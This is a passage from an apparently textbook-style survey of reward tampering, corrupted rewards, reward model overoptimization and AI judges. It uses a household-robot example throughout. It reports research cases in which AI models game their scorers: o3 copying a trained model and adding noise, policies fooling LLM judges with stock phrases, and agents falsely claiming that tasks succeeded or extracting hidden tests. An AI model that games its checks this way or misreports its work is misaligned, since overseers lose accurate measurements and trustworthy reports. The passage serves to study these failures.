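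Regressional and extremal failures can happen without any intention to deceive. A training process that tries many policies and keeps the high scorers will tend to keep some whose scores come from error or from unusual situations. A policy can therefore end up producing misleading observations even though no planner ever did the calculation of steps and rewards on the previous pages.

### Gaming a test and getting better

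Computer scientists have studied the same choice in people who face an algorithm's decision. In *Strategic Classification*, Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues (2016) modelled it as a game. A designer announces a classifier f. A person with features x may then change them to y, at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

In their model, the designer wants the decision that fits a person's original features, so every change to those features counts as gaming. Suppose a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Families can then raise the number by adding books that nobody reads.

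If the designer knows what it costs to change the evidence, the classifier can allow for those changes. In a made-up example, admission to a school is worth 2 units to a family and each extra book costs 0.1, so a family will buy at most 20 books to get in. A school that wants homes with 100 books can therefore ask for 120, but a family that honestly has exactly 100 must then buy 20 more. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute nearly optimal classifiers for one natural class of cost functions, and showed that the general problem is computationally hard. The approach is harder to apply to a household robot, because changing the evidence gets easier as the robot learns new skills, and the designer may not know about those skills.

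Some changes that raise a score are not gaming. A student who studies for an exam, for example, also learns the subject. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, called a change an improvement if it alters the outcome that the score is meant to predict, and gaming if it alters only the features used to predict it. They proved that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Accurate prediction is not enough because a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. If the number of books in a home is such a feature, rewarding it gives people a reason to buy books without improving the outcome.

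For well-being, this suggests scoring causes such as sleep, company and medical treatment instead of effects such as smiles. A robot could then raise its score by calling a doctor. But the reward model still has to observe the doctor's visit, and a robot that can fake a smile on video may also be able to fake evidence of a visit.

### Which signs are costly to fake?

A sign can stay reliable even though people want to fake it, if faking costs them enough. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model a degree can inform employers even if it teaches nothing useful, because less productive workers find it more costly to obtain. If a sign brings a gain g, costs c₁ to someone who has the quality in question and costs c₂ to someone who lacks it, then only the people with the quality will bother to show it when

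c₁ < g < c₂.

So a sign can be hard to produce and still not protect against faking. It can't distinguish robots that did the task from robots that faked it if both need the same effort to produce it, and it is worse than useless if faking it takes less effort than earning it. Laughter may be such a sign, since playing a recording of it takes far less work than keeping five people in good spirits through a winter.

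A long record of different signs is harder to forge. Over a year, a resident's weight, sleep, letters and visits from friends should all be consistent, and a faker would have to arrange each of them. In the constructed grid example, five signs that take 10 steps each to fake would move the break-even point from 13 to 67, but only if each sign needs its own forgery. If all five reach the reward model through one computer, an agent that controls the computer may fake them together in about as many steps as one, and the break-even point stays near 13.

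How hard it is to fake a sign also changes over time, so any estimate of it can go out of date. Convincing video of a person once required an actor and a camera, but generative models now produce it cheaply.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The calculations so far describe an agent that compares plans by the reward they bring. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) denied that training usually produces such an agent. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over a finished task when it can't have both, as a robot would if it chose a high score for a household's happiness over making the household happy.

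Turner argues that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and throw it away. Later the robot may learn that the button triggers reward and that it could press the button itself. Turner expected it not to, because training has shaped it to deal with rubbish, and pressing the button would reshape it into something that leaves rubbish on the floor.

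He answered the objection that training selects for high reward by pointing out that it equally selects for whatever goes along with reward during training, such as clean floors. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care about other things. He also set aside the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because they assume an agent that keeps trying everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

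Turner accepted that AIXI was an exception and would seize control of its reward, but he doubted that any real trained system comes to resemble it as it grows more capable. So he accepted Ring and Orseau's result but disputed its relevance. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without a learned model of the world. He had already said that he had not analysed language models, which learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. These models have read about reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

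The argument offers less protection against faking than against valuing reward for its own sake. If the household robot happens to try the photograph trick during training and it raises the score, training will strengthen the trick just as it strengthens tea-making. Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. That is feasible for one button, but a reward model that scores footage can have many weaknesses, and nobody knows them all.

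Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion about more advanced agents in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. This assumes away every problem with measuring welfare, and two hypotheses still fit all of the agent's experience:

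- the reward equals the number on the box (the distal model);
- the reward equals the number the camera sees (the proximal model).

An agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because it depends on what the camera sees, and the agent will drop the distal model. From then on, its best plan is to control the camera's input.

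The argument needs five assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, plan rationally under uncertainty, and start without a strong bias toward the distal model. It must also be able to experiment without losing much, and to gain lasting control of its reward. Cohen did not think these assumptions always hold, and had himself designed an agent that violates the planning assumption. A chess program violates the bias assumption, because "winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that records wins.

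If all five conditions hold, the agent has no natural stopping point. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, argues that an agent can always spend more energy on guarding the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. This is the same behavior as the survival machine's, with a camera in place of the delusion box.

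On the podcast, Cohen also answered Turner's essay. He imagined an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must find out during each game what counts as success, so it has to treat some observation, such as the on-screen score, as evidence about its goal. That observation arrives through physical equipment that the agent may be able to alter. He also said that evolution is slow and has not had time to adapt people to contraception or sperm banks, but that a training process with a learned model of the world could test policies on such novelties before they occur.

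Much of this disagreement arises because Turner and Cohen have different agents in mind. Turner's robot learned its habits in training and keeps them once deployed, while Cohen's agent keeps working out what its goal is. They come closest to disagreeing directly about the assumption about bias. Cohen granted that an agent with a strong enough bias toward the real task would do the task, and that one could equally say it "just wants to win at chess". Turner gave reasons to expect training to create such a bias. Cohen replied, in effect, that an agent so closed to other hypotheses would be less capable, and that better training methods would weed it out. Neither gave a measurement of the bias in any real system.

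Evidence from 2025 bears more clearly on how much effort faking takes than on why a model does it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on one set of research tasks, and in 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. In one task, o3 had to speed up a program that trains a model. It instead copied a finished model and added noise so that the copy looked freshly trained. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks. This fits the break-even account, since a fake takes less effort to prepare when the scorer is visible. But those tasks also asked for a high score, so o3 may have been following the instructions in a bad way, and the result does not show that o3 is a reward optimizer in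 Turner's sense.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence about the motive. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of harmless tricks, such as stuffing an answer with the words a grader looks for. Given the choice, the trained model preferred graders who knew less, and when it wrote its own reward function, it tended to write one that gave the maximum reward. Training on small tricks can therefore lead a model to seek high scores in new situations. But the model learned by imitating examples of cheating, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning on an honest task would produce the same tendency.

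The 2026 tomato-watering runs by Çağatan and Zhao also don't show whether a model reached the bucket by chance or sought it out. The difference would matter for a household robot. If the robot has only learned one trick that raises its score, it will repeat that trick, and its designers can remove it once they notice, but if it pursues the score itself, it will look for another trick.

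## Can a learner recover the truth from corrupted rewards?

A designer worried about faked evidence could build an agent that treats its score as evidence about how the residents are doing, rather than as its goal, and tries to improve whatever it infers from that evidence. Such an agent gains nothing by fooling itself, but it still has to work out which scores to believe, and more data does not always help.

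Take a made-up case in which a resident's happiness is equally likely to be real or faked, and both always produce a smile on camera. Bayes' rule updates the odds that it is real:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | faked).

A smile has probability 1 whether or not the happiness is real, so observing one doesn't change the odds. The probability of real happiness stays at 0.5 however many smiles the learner observes.

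Suppose a nurse also telephones every week. She reports well-being with probability 0.95 when it is real and 0.2 when it is faked. One good report multiplies the odds that the well-being is real by 4.75, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.1), or about 0.83. A second good report, if independent of the first, raises it to about 0.96.

Suppose the robot then learns to answer the telephone in the resident's voice, so that the nurse reports well-being with probability 0.95 in both cases. Her reports no longer change the odds, so the probability returns to 0.5. A learner that doesn't know about the imitation will keep using the old figure of 0.2 and arrive at 0.83. It therefore needs both a second source and a correct belief about who controls that source.

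### The corrupt-reward decision process

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. They then separated the reward into three parts:

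- the true reward Ṙ(s), which is how good state s really is, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- the corruption function C, which turns the true reward in a state into the reward the agent sees there;
- the observed reward, R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

Where the sensors work, C returns the true reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The agent always knows which state it is in, so only the reward can be false. This makes its task easier than that of a judge with a limited view, who may not know the state either.

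They measured performance by regret. An agent's regret over t steps is the true reward the best policy for its world would have collected, minus the true reward the agent can expect to collect. The agent is given only a class of possible worlds that includes its own, and its worst-case regret is its highest regret in any world in that class.

### Why some assumption is necessary

No agent can do well in every world if the class of worlds includes every possible true reward and every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. They called this a no-free-lunch theorem.

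The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s) and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it acts the same way. Suppose that over 100 steps a policy can earn anything from 0 to 100 in true reward. An agent that earns 70 in one world earns 30 in the mirror world, so its regrets are 30 and 70. Whatever the agent does, the two regrets add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more.

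In the household example, a miserable home could produce the same footage as a contented one. Avoiding suspicious rewards doesn't solve the problem, because if the robot leaves the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

Everitt and colleagues did not find this result surprising, because a reward that could have been corrupted in any way gives no information about the truth. Most people would dismiss the mirror household because of what they already know about smiles. The theorem shows that a learner can't get this knowledge from the rewards alone.

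### A Bayesian agent in an easy world

They next ruled out most of these worlds with a set of assumptions:

- The designers have made sure that rewards are correct in certain safe states, such as the laboratory.
- At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state it likes.
- Good states are common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more.

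They tested two idealised agents, both of which start with a probability for every world in the class and update it by Bayes' rule. One maximises the observed reward it expects, while the other maximises the true reward it expects and uses observed reward only as evidence. As long as two states can be corrupt, there is a class of worlds that satisfies all the assumptions and in which the regret of both agents approaches

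1 − 1/n

per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states that is 0.99, when the largest conceivable regret is 1.

Once the truth-seeking agent has visited every state, its prior beliefs usually make it favour one of them, and it settles there. But the class also contains a world that looks exactly the same to the agent, in which the favoured state is worth only 1/n and a state that looks unimpressive is worth 1. Corrupting two states is enough to create this world. The agent never discovers the mistake because it can observe a state's reward only from inside that state.

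This is a worst-case result, and it requires a suitably chosen class. The truth-seeking agent does as well as possible on average over the worlds it considers, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. It will often be right if those probabilities are sensible, but if they are wrong, the observed rewards will not correct them.

### Corruption that stands out

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) makes a different assumption, that true reward changes gradually between similar states while corruption produces sudden spikes. This allows a learner to identify corrupt rewards without any outside information. The algorithm scores each state by the number or total size of the conflicts between its reward and those of other states, and marks the highest-scoring states as corrupt until the rest are consistent. It then replaces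 each marked state's reward with the lowest value that the remaining states allow.

They tested the algorithm in a small grid where the true reward rose step by step to 10 at the goal, and two corners displayed 11 but were worth 6. An agent trained on the displayed reward went to a false corner and averaged 73 in displayed reward and 48 in true reward. An agent using the algorithm averaged 64 in true reward, as much as an agent that could see the true rewards, but needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn.

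This approach works on a sensor that suddenly jumps to its maximum, like the one in the shower. It is less promising for faked welfare, because a good fake resembles the real thing. A robot could increase the number of staged smiles a little each week, so no single evening would stand out. The designers also have to specify in advance how quickly welfare can change between two situations, which may be nearly as hard as measuring welfare itself.

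### Information from outside the situation

The shower robot can learn the reward for showering only while it stands in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Decoupled feedback lets an agent learn about a situation from outside it. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone about showering.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the difference with two states, each worth 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Either observation could be false, so the agent can rule out only the case where state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and from both it observes 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, those must be the true rewards, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

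Their general theorem guarantees that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe its reward from some safe state;
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of corrupt ones.

In the second case the agent takes a majority vote. If up to two places may be corrupt, five reports will include at least three correct ones, which all agree. The theorem also assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent can keep revisiting them, and that every place outside the q corrupt ones always reports correctly. The truth-seeking Bayesian agent's regret per step then falls to zero. Learning may take a long time, though. For a world with 10 states, 2 actions and at most 5 steps on average between any two states, the proof gives an upper bound of about 20 million steps.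 That bound is for an agent that moves at random, so a better search strategy could be much quicker.

Everitt and colleagues thought two kinds of feedback could realistically meet these conditions. One is stories, which can describe almost any situation and which the agent can receive almost anywhere. The other is careful human evaluation of situations while the agent is back in the laboratory. Researchers have since built training methods on decoupled feedback.

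The guarantee covers corruption that depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. If the people giving the evaluations have all seen the same misleading footage, their reports will agree but be wrong. Everitt and colleagues also left open what happens when the agent can influence the corruption, as it can with Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

Suppose, for example, that the robot can switch on a device, in any room, that garbles everything people tell it. Each state now has two versions, one with the device on and one with it off, so half of all states are corrupt. Since q is then half the number of states, no reward can be observed from more than 2q states. The robot therefore can't use the majority vote and can rely only on safe states, where the device doesn't work.

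### Learning from what people do

An agent might avoid false rewards by watching people and inferring what they want from their actions. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the person being watched is acting on the true reward. Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which such an agent fails, although some researchers had argued that it has no incentive to corrupt its evidence.

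Their example has two abstract states, represented here by a bedroom and a lounge. The robot can take a resident to either room, or wait and let the resident act. If it waits in the bedroom, the resident stays there whatever they try to do. If it waits in the lounge, it always perceives the resident trying to stay, but half the time they end up in the bedroom. Two explanations are consistent with what the robot observes.

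| | The resident prefers the bedroom | The resident prefers the lounge |
|---|---|---|
| What the resident does in the lounge | Tries to leave | Tries to stay |
| What the robot perceives | An attempt to stay | An attempt to stay |
| Chance of ending up in the bedroom | 50%, because leaving is difficult | 50%, because staying is difficult |
| The robot's perception in the lounge | Faulty | Correct |

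The robot will see the same thing under both explanations, however long it watches. If it considers the sensors more likely to be working than faulty, it will conclude that the resident likes the lounge and keep them there permanently. When the resident actually prefers the bedroom, the robot's regret is as large as it can be. The conditions for decoupled feedback do not hold here because only the lounge provides evidence about what the resident prefers.

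This example is much more contrived than the shower example. Everitt and colleagues suggested that agents learning from human actions may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't check its rewards from outside can still avoid relying on a single reward. *Quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random from the better options instead of taking the one that looks best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick will probably be fine, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

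In the version that Everitt and colleagues analysed, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose q of the S states are corrupt. Under the assumption that good states are common, at least (1 − δ)S states reach the threshold, and at most q of these are fakes. With the best choice of δ, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

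With 1 corrupt state in 1,000, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06. The two Bayesian agents could have regret close to 1 under the same assumptions.

The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The researchers compared the quantiliser with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and with softmax, a variant that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

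| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantiliser's observed reward was about the same, but it earned far more true reward than Q-learning when there were several goal tiles. Its results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. Even with four goal tiles, the standard deviations were 0.32 to 0.39.

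The results with one goal tile show that the formula can give a bad value of δ. For one corrupt tile in 25 it gives δ = 0.8, which was the quantiliser's worst setting in that test, at 0.049. The guarantee didn't apply because most tiles were worth only 0.1, and it assumes that good states are common.

Quantilisation therefore depends on good options outnumbering fake ones. Everitt and colleagues thought this might hold in a boat-racing game where an agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser could accept the lower score and choose from many winning policies. For a household robot, the number of fakes depends on its abilities. If it knows a hundred ways to stage a cheerful evening and three ways to bring about a real one, a random choice will usually be a fake. Choosing among whole policies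 adds another difficulty, because hundreds of policies may get their reward from the same photograph in front of the camera. The general version of the method requires the policies to get their reward from separate sets of states, and Everitt and colleagues said it was unsuitable for practical use.

Researchers have since disagreed about how useful it is to limit optimisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that such limits would weaken an agent's planning in general and probably wouldn't be worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for moderate limits. In its model, a very capable agent that fully optimises a fixed proxy is safe only if the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. But even a proxy with very little information can improve on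 an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it gently enough. The paper's main theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another, which is too pessimistic for welfare. The result about gentle optimisation also doesn't specify how gentle the optimisation should be.

### Mistaking means for ends

The corrupt-reward model assumes that a correct reward exists and that a working sensor would report it. A model that learns rewards from people's choices may learn the wrong reward even if nobody has tampered with anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that misunderstood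 her choice would cook more vegetables.

A reward model trained on comparisons between clips usually learns rewards whose sum over each clip predicts which clip people will choose. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues modelled this by adding to each clip's total the *value* of its final state, which is the future reward a person expects from that state compared with the long-run average. They proved that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the model receives unlimited data, the reward it learns equals the value plus a constant. So the model learns what people expect to lead to good things, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

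Their main example has three states, and the numbers here are illustrative. An agent waits in an ordinary state worth 0 for 100 steps on average, passes through an unpleasant "means" state worth −1, reaches an "end" state worth 100, and returns to the start. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward gives the means state 5 instead of −1, the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step by the learned reward, but staying in the means state forever earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and the person gets −1 on every step.

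Something similar happened when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018, an experiment that Marklund and colleagues discuss. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist trained on choices between transcripts might learn to reward the one-minute successes and repeat them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

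The proof of severe harm covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of confusing ends with means is probably too strict for real systems. They expect trouble mainly where the end is hard to reach often and the means is easy to repeat. Smiles and laughs may be such means. If raters prefer clips that end with a laugh because they expect a good evening to follow, the reward model may give the laugh credit for the whole evening, and a robot can get many laughs in one evening. This problem is additional to that of faked signs, because the raters saw a real laugh and made a sensible choice.

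Expert demonstrations leave a related ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the known result that different reward functions can produce exactly the same expert behaviour. For example, adding reward for reaching certain states and subtracting it again for leaving them can leave the expert's best actions unchanged. This ambiguity may be harmless in the environment where the model learned the reward. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited, idealised feedback from one environment can fail to resolve rewards that matter in another. It recommends choosing several environments that together remove the ambiguity. For a happiness detector, these should include homes where people smile when they are unhappy and homes where happy people don't smile.

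## How easily are trained reward models fooled?

Designers usually test a trained reward model on examples kept out of its training and report how often it is right. That figure covers only the test examples, but an agent in training produces its own and favours the ones that score highest. A few mistakenly high scores can therefore matter more than all the cases the model gets right.

Suppose the household robot can choose among 1,000,000 plans for an evening. Ten are fakes, such as feeding old footage to the cameras, and the reward model scores all ten above every honest plan. It scores the other 999,990 correctly, so it is right on 99.999% of plans. If the designer tests it on 1,000 plans drawn at random, the sample has a 99% chance of containing no fakes, in which case the model gets a perfect result. But a robot that searches the whole list for the highest-scoring plan will choose a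 fake.

The risk is lower if the robot searches fewer plans. The table shows what happens when it picks some of the plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score among them.

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is a fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The reward model's accuracy is the same in every row. A less accurate model could even be safer. If it scored 10,000 honest plans far too low but ranked the ten fakes last, it would be right on only 99% of plans, but the plan it scored highest would be honest.

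### Pushing the score too far

Measuring this effect in a real system requires knowing the true score, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they defined its score as the true score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

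A language model next tried to score well with one of the small models. In best-of-n sampling, it wrote n answers and the small model picked its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the small model supplied the reward. Gao and colleagues tracked how far the policy had moved from where it started, using a distance d, the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. The gold score followed two simple formulas:

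best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, α reflects how quickly the gain builds up at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at R = 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. By d = 5 the gain has fallen to zero, although the small model's score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

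Policies trained against larger reward models reached higher gold scores and declined more slowly. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't. The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

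Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warned against extrapolating to stronger policies. Their set-up also leaves out any gap between what people label as good and what they want. For welfare, that gap may be larger than the one they measured.

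Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits those methods too, so the problem persists without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

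√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more true gain and risks a loss. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful limit on K by only about 2.3. Where data is the constraint, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10¹⁶. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. Its derivation treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, which is too pessimistic because similar answers tend to be similarly good. The théory is also too optimistic in one respect, since it doesn't include answers designed to look good.

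### Judges that accept empty answers

Many developers now use a language model as the reward model. This AI judge is given an answer, often alongside a correct one, and returns a verdict. It has far better language comprehension than the small reward models of 2022, but it makes some errors that no human grader would.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one of these errors when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was producing only stock phrases that introduce a solution. The judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, was given the correct answers but kept marking these phrases as correct. Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten answers without content. Two large open models accepted one of the phrases 60% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o's error rate reached 35% on answers that contained only punctuation.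 OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1% of the empty answers on average in one set of questions, but in another set o1 accepted one phrase 11% of the time. Neither taking a majority vote among several verdicts nor asking the judge to reason first reliably helped.

A judge can have such a flaw for years without any policy finding it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict which flaws a policy will find. They multiplied three numbers to get what they called a trick's exposure:

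exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 0.4% of answers and is accepted by the judge 90% of the time earns about 0.9 false rewards per step. A trick that appears in 3% of answers earns about 3.1, even if the judge accepts it only 40% of the time, so training should reinforce it first. In the main experiments, policies exploited a judge in 12 of 36 runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

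The judges in these experiments were good by the usual standard. Lyu and colleagues measured the accuracy of six, which scored between 93% and 99% on the policy's ordinary answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. One judge was a further-trained version of another. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of these two (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate (93.3%) in only one of three. As in the million-plan example, the cruder model was safer, though this comparison rests on only six runs.

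No policy exploited a judge on easy problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so it reinforces an accepted trick most strongly when honest attempts usually fail. The reinforcement was about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems as on easy ones. This is a concern for the household robot, because making an unhappy person happy is hard and most honest attempts may fail.

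These runs provide little evidence of how often the problem arises unprompted. The policy was small and produced the tricks by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training. Policies trained without the added tricks didn't exploit any judge within 300 steps. One of the seven judges accepted almost none of the tricks, and no policy exploited it.

### Work that looks finished

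Agents that book flights or operate a computer leave a record of their actions, which a judge can use to assess whether the task is complete. The record usually ends with the agent's own account, which may be false.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' accounts of their work with the databases the agents were supposed to change. In 1,730 failed customer-service tasks, the agent claimed success 616 times, or 36%. Five AI judges then tried to separate false claims from true ones. This ability is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language influenced the judges' verdicts whether or not the agent had done the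 work.

Simple programs that count words did better, with an AUC of 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen, because Advani trained them on cases with known outcomes. The programs had learned how these particular agents write when wrong. An agent rewarded for getting past such a program could probably learn to write differently, but the study didn't test this.

In the customer-service tasks, false claims made up 45% of failures for an airline and 47% for a shop, but only 3% for a telephone company. In the telephone tasks, a simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggested that this might explain the difference, but noted that it would need to be confirmed in other settings.

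A judge that looks for evidence that a task failed can often find it. *RUIBench* (2026) tested agents that operate robots, and in one comparison 87.5% of failed attempts ended with a claim of completion. Telling the agent which of its individual actions had failed reduced that share only to 81.2%. A robot can grasp and place every object successfully and still leave the room in the wrong state. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70% of one agent's false claims and 81% of another's.

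Other failures are harder to see from a record. *OSReward* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which a plausible formula and a completed save drew attention away from a result of zero, which contradicted the figures on the same sheet. In another case, several judges accepted a run that read like a finished task, although a person had marked it as failed. A judge can do better by opening the application and checking the result. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026) does this, and it rejected more false claims than one that saw only selected images. This works for a spreadsheet because the program stores the true state in a file, but a judge can't check a resident's happiness this way because no file stores it.

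False success can also distort measurements of what an AI system can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. On some tasks the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies, for instance by extracting information about hidden tests. METR detected more of this cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

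The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures, its standard practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have reported an estimate more than 20 times as high as the standard one.

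METR also said that a lower cheating rate in a later model might mean the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection, and that a pre-release evaluation couldn't determine which. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Synthetic faces and voices

For the household robot, the most direct test is whether a model can tell that a face or voice is artificial. A robot able to generate video could show its reward model fake footage of residents smiling and chatting all evening. Research on deepfakes (synthetic or altered media that pass for real) shows how well current detectors would catch such fakes.

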